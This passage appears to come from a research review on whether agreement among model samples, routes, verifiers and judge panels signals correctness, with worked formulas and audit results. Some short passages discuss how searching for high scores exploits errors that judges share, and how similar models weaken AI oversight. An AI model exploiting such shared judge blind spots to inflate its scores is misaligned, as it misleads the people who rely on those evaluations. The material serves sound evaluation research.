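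Disagreement was still a useful guide in the researchers' own experiments. They trained five networks on a simple square wave, and the places where the networks disagreed matched their errors quite well, though not perfectly. The ensemble also learned faster when each new training example was the point of greatest disagreement among 800 random points, rather than a point chosen at random.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend this analysis to panels of language models that score the quality of responses. In their simplest model, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part uⱼ, all independent of one another. For J judges,

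variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

where disagreement is the judges' mean squared distance from their average score. Adding judges shrinks the individual part of the error and leaves the shared part untouched. The shared part doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement at all. With five judges and Var(u) = 1, expected disagreement is 0.8 whatever the shared error. The average score has an error variance of 0.2 if there is no shared error and 1.2 if Var(c) is 1.

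The variance can also be expressed as an effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). When Var(c) and Var(u) are both 1, ρ is 0.5, and five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. At that value of ρ, adding more judges never raises the effective number above two.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores can recover the judges' shared error without further assumptions. Suppose every judge overrates long responses by one point. The scores would be the same if long responses really were one point better and the judges rated them correctly. More generally, adding any amount h, which can vary from response to response, to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged, and therefore every statistic computed from the scores.

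Shared error becomes more harmful when a system searches for high scores. A system that generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score will tend to keep responses that the judges overrate. If the error in the average score is normally distributed with mean zero and variance v for each prompt, the score will overstate the chosen response's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. For K = 100, that limit is 1.4 points in the five-judge example without shared error and 3.3 points with it. The limit grows slowly but without bound as K increases.

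Measuring shared error requires some outside information about quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. If the anchor is a single stronger model, its own mistakes look like errors shared by all the judges. For example, if the anchor's error is independent of theirs and has variance 0.5, the estimated error variance of the five-judge average rises from 1.2 to 1.7, while disagreement doesn't change. Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The designer measures the judges' errors against each anchor separately and takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels the anchors' own noise. The independence assumption is easier to defend for two very different anchors, such as an exact checking program and a separate model, than for two similar language models.

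### More samples from the same model

Repeated samples from one model have a shared error too, which is whatever the model tends to get wrong. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate it from the noise of sampling. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain answer to a question, and let y be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system that draws n samples estimates p by the share that give the answer. If it uses this share as its confidence, the expected squared error is

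p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

They call p(1 − p)/n the estimation error and (p − y)² the model error. More samples reduce only the estimation error.

Suppose the assistant's model answers the apixaban question with 5 mg, which is wrong, 70% of the time and with 2.5 mg 30% of the time. For the 5 mg answer, the estimation error is 0.07 with three samples and 0.002 with a hundred, but the model error is 0.49 in both cases. With enough samples, self-consistency settles at 0.7, as it would if 5 mg were right.

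Majority voting on this question becomes less accurate as the number of samples grows. One sample is right 30% of the time, a majority of three 22%, and a majority of eleven 8%. For the same reason, voting helps on questions the model gets right more often than wrong. A rise in accuracy across a whole benchmark as samples are added may therefore combine questions that improved with questions that got worse.

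Zhou and colleagues use the split to design a faster method. It adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the different reasoning paths leading to each answer, rather than counting samples, and discards answers with very low totals. On four sets of mathematics problems, it matched the accuracy of self-consistency with at most half as many samples. Adding up probabilities makes the estimation error shrink much faster, usually exponentially in n. The model error is still (p − y)², so on the apixaban question the assistant would still become 70% confident in the wrong dose, but with fewer samples.

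## Audits of repeated answers from one model

How often a model repeats the same error depends on the model and the questions, so researchers measure it by asking each model the same questions many times and checking its answers against an answer key.

### From ten samples to a score

Suppose the assistant asks its model a dosage question ten times. Seven samples give 5 mg, two give 2.5 mg and one gives 10 mg. Self-consistency is 7/10 = 0.7, however the other three samples split. Entropy takes the whole split into account. If pᵢ is the share of samples that give answer i, then

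H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when all ten samples agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two do. If the three dissenting samples had each contained a different dose, self-consistency would still be 0.7, but entropy would be 0.94.

For free text, both scores depend on grouping answers by meaning, because "5 mg twice daily" and "one 5 mg tablet every 12 hours" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute semantic entropy in four steps:

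1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Compare the answers using a natural-language-inference model, which judges whether one statement implies another. Answers that imply each other go into the same group.
3. Work out each group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy of those shares.

If all ten samples in the example had used different wording, entropy over the exact text would be 2.30, but entropy over the three meanings would still be 0.80.

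Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that might well change if the model is sampled again. The method misses a mistake that the model makes every time, because the entropy of the answers is then zero.

The grouping step adds almost nothing when answers are already numbers or letters. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, took five samples per prompt from two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. Entropy with and without grouping had nearly the same AUROC, between 0.61 and 0.80 depending on the model. The answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%) when all five samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 61 of 99 (61.6%) when they didn't. Any disagreement was a strong warning, but all five samples agreed in 40 of the 101 errors.

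Formatting prompts, such as a request for three colours as a JSON array, inflate these figures somewhat. They accounted for about 30 of the errors. On these prompts, the researchers compared samples by whether each met the required format, which is also how they scored correctness. A system that can check the format directly doesn't need a risk signal for it. AUROC was 0.96 on the formatting prompts, 0.68 on arithmetic word problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

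### Ding's audit of 265,000 samples

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, ran a much larger audit on harder questions. Fifty-three people from a graduate computer science course sampled models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 times per question, for a total of 265,000 samples. Each person ran one of three comparisons:

- GPT-4.1 nano against the larger GPT-4.1 mini
- mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to reason step by step
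- mini against the full GPT-4.1

The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The assignments overlapped, so an average of 2.5 people ran each question in each condition.

Ding compared self-consistency with whether the majority answer was right, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. All twelve correlations (six conditions on two benchmarks) were positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Even a perfect signal wouldn't reach 1, because correctness has only two values. If half of the answers were right, a perfect ranking without ties would score about 0.87. The correlations are still weak, especially on GPQA, where none exceeded 0.38. One likely reason is that a wrong GPQA answer can only be one of three letters, so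 wrong samples match more often than on AIME.

A positive link between self-consistency and correctness is common. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found one across 36 combinations of model and dataset, while noting that self-consistency is not a probability of being right. Ding's GPQA results show how far the two can diverge:

| Model on GPQA | Error rate, all answers | Share of answers with self-consistency of 0.8 or more | Error rate among those |
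| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 repeated its answers most often but was slightly less accurate than mini. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for all its answers, so selecting for agreement barely reduced errors. For mini with chain of thought, the same threshold cut the error rate from 42% to 28%. Ding suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage may make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate, but the audit doesn't identify the cause.

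Chain-of-thought prompting raised the share of correct samples by about seven percentage points on both GPQA and AIME. Its effect on the link between agreement and correctness was borderline on GPQA and undetectable on AIME.

### Repeated errors and the order of the options

The same high-agreement errors often came back when a different person ran the question with a different prompt. Ding counted a question as confidently wrong if self-consistency was at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples were right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 28% of questions were confidently wrong for every person who ran them, and 50% for at least one. On two questions whose right answer was B, everyone who ran them got C as the majority answer, across several models. Often only two or three people ran a question, and a few GPQA questions seem to have a wrong answer key, but errors that recur across people and prompts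 aren't sampling noise.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding tested mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, sampling each model 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. After shuffling, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The majority chose the same content in every order on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models picked option D about 15% of the time regardless of its content, compared with 25% for an even spread.

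The drops in accuracy are uncertain because they were measured on only 48 questions. But a model biased toward one answer letter will repeat that letter in every sample, and self-consistency will count the repetition as confidence. A designer could reshuffle the options before each sample so that this bias shows up as disagreement.

### Saving samples and choosing a model

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, with the same majority error rate. For mini with chain of thought, it used 82% fewer. The rule only requires early samples to predict later ones, which they do equally well when the model is consistently wrong.

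A signal for choosing which model should answer must be linked to correctness, and self-consistency failed this test. Ding simulated a cascade that starts with a cheap model and escalates to a more expensive one when self-consistency is low. At best, it answered 36% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 34% for escalating at random and 40% for always using mini. The cascade sent its doubtful cases to GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate than mini. A perfect router would have reached 44%, so a better signal could have improved accuracy.

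The audit has several weaknesses. The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025, and nobody recorded which versions the participants used or when. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Ding also chose the two main comparisons, chain of thought and GPT-4.1 against mini, after seeing earlier analyses, so the p-values for these comparisons are descriptive. Ding later repeated the GPT-4.1 comparison with recorded versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than mini (0.89 against 0.82), and both were 48% accurate, but the test was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement tracked correctness less well than mini's. In smaller side studies, stated confidence was not clearly better than self-consistency, and some of the errors also appeared in Claude models.

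### Small models and reasoning models

Small models often repeat the same errors on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. A majority vote over the 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna had predicted a rate of at least 33% and confirmed the prediction on 151 held-out questions. These percentages include questions with very small losses, and average accuracy rose slightly because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

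On the questions where each model's answers agreed most, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, while Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, which is close to guessing. Llama did worse on these questions than on those where its answers agreed least. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepts the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% of them agree and otherwise takes a vote among 64. As in Ding's simulation, the rule saved samples (about a third) without improving accuracy.

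Ding hadn't tested models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. That isolates the effect of reasoning, since everything else about the model stays the same. Althoubi took eight samples per problem on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong samples matched. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples match is

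C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

For five wrong samples that split 4 and 1, C is 12/20 = 0.6.

Switching reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on GPQA. It also rose in all nine comparisons that could be limited to problems where both modes made at least two errors. So the increase doesn't arise merely because reasoning leaves a harder set of problems unsolved. (It can't explain Bahuguna's results, though, because neither of those models has a reasoning mode.)

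Agreement also became a slightly worse signal with reasoning switched on. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger. On the other four benchmarks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger. The differences weren't consistent on every benchmark, and these AUROCs are still high. Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. However, agreement is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

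Part of the gap between benchmarks comes from guessing. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers to multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so a signal can do no better than chance at separating them. The highest AUROC it can reach is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Agreement had an AUROC of only 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA. The model's accuracy was 38.6%, so by this formula more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no signal computed from its outputs could have scored above about 0.735. Agreement was still a poor signal on GPQA, but less poor than it seems when 0.605 is compared with a perfect score of 1.

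*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors in which every sample gives the same wrong answer, and found that they stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. Althoubi quotes the paper's AUROC figures for semantic entropy, which are 0.88 on errors that vary between samples and 0.46 on errors that don't. The second score is low because unanimous errors have zero entropy. They can tie with right answers but never rank as riskier, so AUROC on them can't exceed 0.5.

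### Different routes to the same answer

A model that makes the same mistake every time it answers a question directly may give a different answer when it has to work the answer out another way. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested this with nine models, including GPT-5.1, on 1,433 questions that need several facts. One example is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The model answers this directly, then again with the question broken into steps: listing the founding members, naming their capitals, and picking the northernmost. Under the researchers' rule, called disagreement-based abstention, the system replies "I don't know" if the two final answers conflict.

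The model received all the steps at once in one setup and one at a time in another. For GPT-5.1, disagreement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81 across six datasets. With all the steps at once, disagreement worked better than asking the model "Are you sure?" on four of the six. On CRAG, one of the other two, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer by both routes, and asking whether it was sure worked better. Abstaining if either check failed worked better still.

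Some of the paper's other measures make the method look stronger than it is. The F1 score combines the share of rejected answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the system rejects. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, abstention scored 0.93, but the model's direct answers were wrong 88% of the time, so rejecting every answer would have scored about the same.

The paper also reports a "reliability multiplier", the number of correct answers on which the routes agreed divided by the number of correct answers on which they disagreed. It exceeded 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one dataset. A model whose routes agreed on 98% of questions would score 49 even if agreement were unrelated to correctness. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and by that measure disagreement between routes is useful but far from reliable.

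*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) similarly compares a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches in steps. Asked who was First Lady when World War II ended, a model can answer directly, or first name the president at the time and then name his wife. Operadic consistency is the degree to which the two final answers agree. The term comes from operads, which are mathematical structures for operations that feed into one another.

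Across twelve models, those with higher operadic consistency were also more accurate. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.94 on each of four datasets. Self-consistency over ten samples had a correlation with accuracy of about 0.9 on two of the datasets and 0.45 on the other two. These correlations help a designer compare models, but they don't show which of a model's answers are wrong.

For individual answers, the researchers added operadic consistency to self-consistency over three samples and tested the combined score on models they hadn't used to fit it. AUROC rose by between 0.09 and 0.16. They call this an equal-cost comparison because each signal takes three model calls. But the combined score needs both signals, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls. The gain over self-consistency with ten samples was smaller but positive on every dataset.

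For five reasoning models, the steps came from each model's own written reasoning. Self-consistency was a better single predictor than operadic consistency on these models, but the two signals were only weakly correlated (0.39), and adding operadic consistency raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.13. The low correlation is the best evidence that a second route to the answer adds information that more samples from the first route don't.

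Both studies depend on good decompositions. Madhwal and colleagues had a strong model write the steps and then checked every one by hand, which a deployed system can't do. A second route also doesn't help if both routes rely on the same false fact, such as the outdated weight in the apixaban case.

An audit can also compare the reasoning behind the answers. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four outputs said New York, but each was based on a different company. The paper's method combines the entropy of the answers, a score for contradictions between reasoning paths, and two other checks. Overall, it detected errors better than methods that compare only answers.

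### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

Some designers use agreement to shorten a single chain of reasoning. The system repeatedly interrupts the model to ask for its current answer. When several answers in a row match, the system stops the model and keeps that answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) calls this self-consensus and tests whether any version of it is safe.

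The researchers recorded the full reasoning of two models on three sets of competition mathematics problems and replayed 3,520 stopping rules on the recordings. The rules differed in how often the model had to give an answer, how many recent answers were compared and how many of those had to match. The researchers had set three standards in advance. The loosest required a saving of at least 30% of tokens with a loss of no more than 3.5 percentage points in accuracy, and the strictest required a saving of 10% with a loss of no more than 1 point. No rule met any of the standards. Only 40 rules kept the loss within 1 point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of tokens.

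The matching answers were often placeholders. On one problem, a model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. The researchers also used two different wordings to ask for an answer at the same point in the reasoning. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, which suggests that the model had not yet settled on an answer.

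Requiring more matches before stopping made stopping safer but removed most of the token savings. A rule that required twelve matches saved 32% of tokens, but in 216 cases it kept an answer that the model later abandoned. Continuing would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of those cases, while stopping preserved a right answer in only 16.

Ding's stopping rule avoided this problem because each sample was a complete answer generated separately. Successive answers from one chain share almost all of their reasoning, so a match mostly shows that the answer hasn't changed yet.

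Early stopping itself is feasible. The DEER rule, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met all three standards. Under the strictest standard, it reduced accuracy by 0.33 points and token use by 28%. The pattern held on two other models, though the tests cover only mathematics and rules that use agreement alone.

### From labelled questions to live use

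The error rate among accepted answers in live use depends on both how well the signal separates right from wrong answers and how often the model is wrong there. In the data from Arana and colleagues, all five samples agreed on 91% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall error rate was 19%, and 9.5% of unanimous answers were wrong. If those agreement rates held elsewhere, about 2% of unanimous answers would be wrong where the model errs 5% of the time, and about 30% would be wrong where it errs half the time.

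The percentages also change with difficulty. Ding's figures imply that GPT-4.1 reached a self-consistency of 0.8 on about 83% of the GPQA questions it got right and 71% of those it got wrong. A designer who had measured the signal on easy questions would expect a much wider gap.

Replacing the model can also invalidate a threshold. Althoubi fitted a score combining six signals to one family of models and applied it to another. The ranking of answers mostly held, but calibration could get much worse. On Olmo 3 models, a score fitted to Gemma 3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo 3. All of these audits also used models older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, so none of their error rates should carry over unchanged.

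Detecting errors doesn't guarantee that a system can correct them. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, considers a system that replaces the answers a signal flags. Let e be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r the share of those that the replacement fixes, and h the share of right answers among the flagged that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

Δ = P(flagged) × [er − (1 − e)h]

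If 60% of flagged answers are wrong, and replacing the flagged answers corrects 30% of the wrong ones but makes 20% of the right ones wrong, the system gains 10 correct answers per 100 flagged. If replacement corrects none, the system gains nothing, however good the signal. In one of Sethi's tests, a signal based on rewording the prompt had an AUROC of 0.99, but the system that used it did no better than one taking a single sample, and it made more than four times as many model calls.

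Live trials also need enough errors to correct, because a system can improve only answers that were wrong. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a two-sided paired test needs at least six improvements to show a benefit, even with no losses. One of Sethi's test sets contained only four errors that the system could have fixed. An assistant that errs on 5% of questions would need about 120 labelled cases to produce six errors, and the replacement would have to fix all six.

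## Audits that compare different models

If a model makes the same mistake every time, more samples from it won't expose the mistake. A second model from another developer might, because its training methods and data differ. It may assign a low probability to an answer that the first model gives with near certainty. In the apixaban case, most of the assistant's samples gave 5 mg, while the other company's model gave 2.5 mg.

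*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested whether adding an answer from a different model helps more than adding another sample from the same model. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated samples from the best single model and 0.42 across six models of similar accuracy. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the best model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

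A designer can either compare both models' answers to the same question or have the second model score the first model's answer.

### Scoring one model's answer with another

A model that scores another's answer is a verifier model. It doesn't have to write anything. It can read the question and the answer in a single pass, and its probability for each token of the answer shows how plausible it finds that token. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, derive two signals from this pass. The first is cross-model perplexity:

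CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln pᵥ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the first model's answer, T is the number of tokens, and pᵥ is the verifier's probability. The formula averages the verifier's surprise over the answer's tokens and then takes the exponential. Suppose the verifier gives the tokens of a two-token answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Their surprises are 0.69 and 1.39, the average is 1.04, and the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.83. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the verifier gives every token a probability of 1.

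The second signal, cross-model entropy, measures how unsure the verifier is at each position, whichever token the first model chose there:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w pᵥ(w | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ln pᵥ(w | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token w in the verifier's vocabulary. Perplexity and entropy can differ a lot. If a verifier gives a one-token answer a probability of 1% and some other token 99%, the perplexity is 100, but the entropy is only 0.06 because nearly all the probability is on one token. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, including the answer, the perplexity is still 100, but the entropy is 4.6 because none of those tokens is more likely than the others.

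### How well the verifier's scores rank errors

Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models, with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters, from five families. They paired the models so that the verifier was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. The questions came from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions, with or without a passage to read) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The baseline was the checked model's own average entropy over its answer. The table gives the mean AUROC over 14 or 15 model pairs.

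| Benchmark | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

The verifier helped most on MMLU. The clearest case was OLMo-7B, whose own entropy was no better than chance at finding its errors (AUROC 0.503), while Qwen-7B's perplexity was much better (0.896). On trivia questions with a passage, the first model's own uncertainty did about as well as the best verifier signal. Without a passage, it did better than both verifier signals.

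The worst result came when Mistral-7B answered trivia questions with a passage provided and Qwen-7B, which was almost equally accurate, checked the answers. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana think the two models had the same knowledge gaps. Shared gaps may not fully explain the result, because Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored even lower (0.30), which suggests a problem with scoring answers token by token. Gorbett and Jana note elsewhere that perplexity can penalise a correct answer for its wording.

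Having the second model answer the question and checking whether the two answers matched worked even better. On pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points, this comparison had a mean AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, 0.782 and 0.789 on the two versions of TriviaQA, and 0.898 on GSM8K. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.623 on the same GSM8K pairs. Two wrong numbers rarely match by accident, and some of the second models got 84% to 90% of the GSM8K problems right, so comparing answers with them was close to checking an answer key. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct worked poorly, with a mean AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60.

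The case for perplexity is therefore mostly that it saves compute, since reading a long answer takes much less than writing one. That saving is small on MMLU, where perplexity did best, because each answer is a single letter. In pairs such as OLMo and Qwen, the verifier is also more accurate than the model it checks. Qwen got 72% of the MMLU questions right and OLMo got 56%, so anyone who can run Qwen on every question might just use Qwen's answers. The tests don't show whether a weaker verifier can catch a stronger model's errors.

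### When both models are wrong

A second model can only expose an error that it doesn't repeat. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often models repeat each other's errors. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models choosing among the wrong options at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm matched more often than random choice would predict. On Helm,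 Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A regression on the Helm data puts that likelihood at 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and at 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company added about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another eight.

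Part of this trend has a less worrying explanation. When the answer key is wrong, good models that all give the true answer appear to share an error. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found 160 questions that all of them missed. At least 36 models chose the same option on seven of these questions, and six of the seven had a faulty key or more than one right answer. Such faults make up a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve. If 2% of a key is wrong and models give the true answer on those questions, the faults make up 5% of the errors of a model that scores 60% and 20% of the errors of one that scores 90%. Faulty keys can't explain most of the pattern, though. Bradley believes the key is right in most cases, and the models' wrong answers matched far more often than chance across thousands of questions.

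Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their score, CAPA, compares how much two models agree with how much they would agree if they were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement depends only on their accuracies and the number of options. Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions should agree 0.9² + 0.1²/3 = 81.3% of the time. If they agree 87% of the time, κ is (0.87 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.30. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than they would if they were independent. Because expected agreement ignores the difficulty of individual questions, questions that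 are hard for every model also raise κ.

Models also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, at 51% against 41%. Across all the models, similarity to the judge correlated with higher marks even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores, especially if they came from the judge's company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

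Ding also checked whether GPT-4.1's errors on the GPQA science questions appeared in another provider's models, using 46 questions and ten samples per question from each of three Claude models. GPT-4.1 tends not to choose option D, whatever its content, and wrong answers from two models with similar tendencies would match by chance more than a third of the time. Ding therefore estimated the rate of chance matches by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions.

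| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The counts are tiny, and the Opus result could be chance (p = 0.07). On the shared errors, though, GPT-4.1's self-consistency averaged at least 0.84 and the Claude models' averaged at least 0.70, so a system that required both high self-consistency and agreement between providers would have accepted many of these errors. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and at least one of those six may have a faulty answer key.

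### A panel of nine judges

If models share many errors, adding more of them may help less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

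The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The effective number of judges is therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Kohli also simulated judges with the same error patterns but independent mistakes, and a majority of those would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (Picking out the best member requires labels.)

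Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Changing how the votes were counted didn't help much either, and the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%. The effective number of judges was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the human labels matched, so the shared errors don't seem to come only from the many items that are ambiguous even to people.

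Kohli stresses how often unanimous verdicts were wrong. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was wrong four times as often (36.9%) on the 681 items with any disagreement. Only 29 of the panel's 280 or so errors were unanimous, so disagreement flagged about 90% of the errors, but it also flagged 68% of all items.

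### Questions that every model fails

Pairwise correlations don't show how often all the models in a group get the same question wrong. Suppose three models answer four questions. Each entry in the table lists the models that get the question wrong.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | A, B, C | A | B | C |
| Second group | none | A, B | A, C | B, C |

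In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are identical. But the models in the first group are all wrong together on one question, while on every question at least one model in the second group is right.

Chen uses β for the share of problems that every model gets wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting, routing or escalation, can't be right when all of them are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, so β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model was right on 83.6% of the problems, and a perfect selector would have been right on 94.8%.

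A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a β of only 2.1%. The underestimate grew with the number of models, from none for two models to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Some of the 17 failures may not be real, because Chen used an automatic grader to compare answers with the key, and an earlier version of it had marked some wordy models unfairly.

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failure. On each of 130 GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right option, so β was zero. This is weak reassurance, because 52 models guessing at random among four options would almost never all miss. When Chen asked 79 of the questions as free text, without the options, and had a panel of five models grade the replies, every model failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). Ding, like Kim and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often models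 choose the same wrong answer, so the rates they found may not apply to open questions. They may be too high, because fixed options push wrong models toward the same few answers, or too low, because the options let a model that doesn't know the answer guess it.

Even when some model is right, a system still needs a way to pick it. On an easier mix of questions, the best single model of 15 was right 92.3% of the time, and picking a correct model whenever there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting from the question which model to use. The best closed 9% of that gap, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

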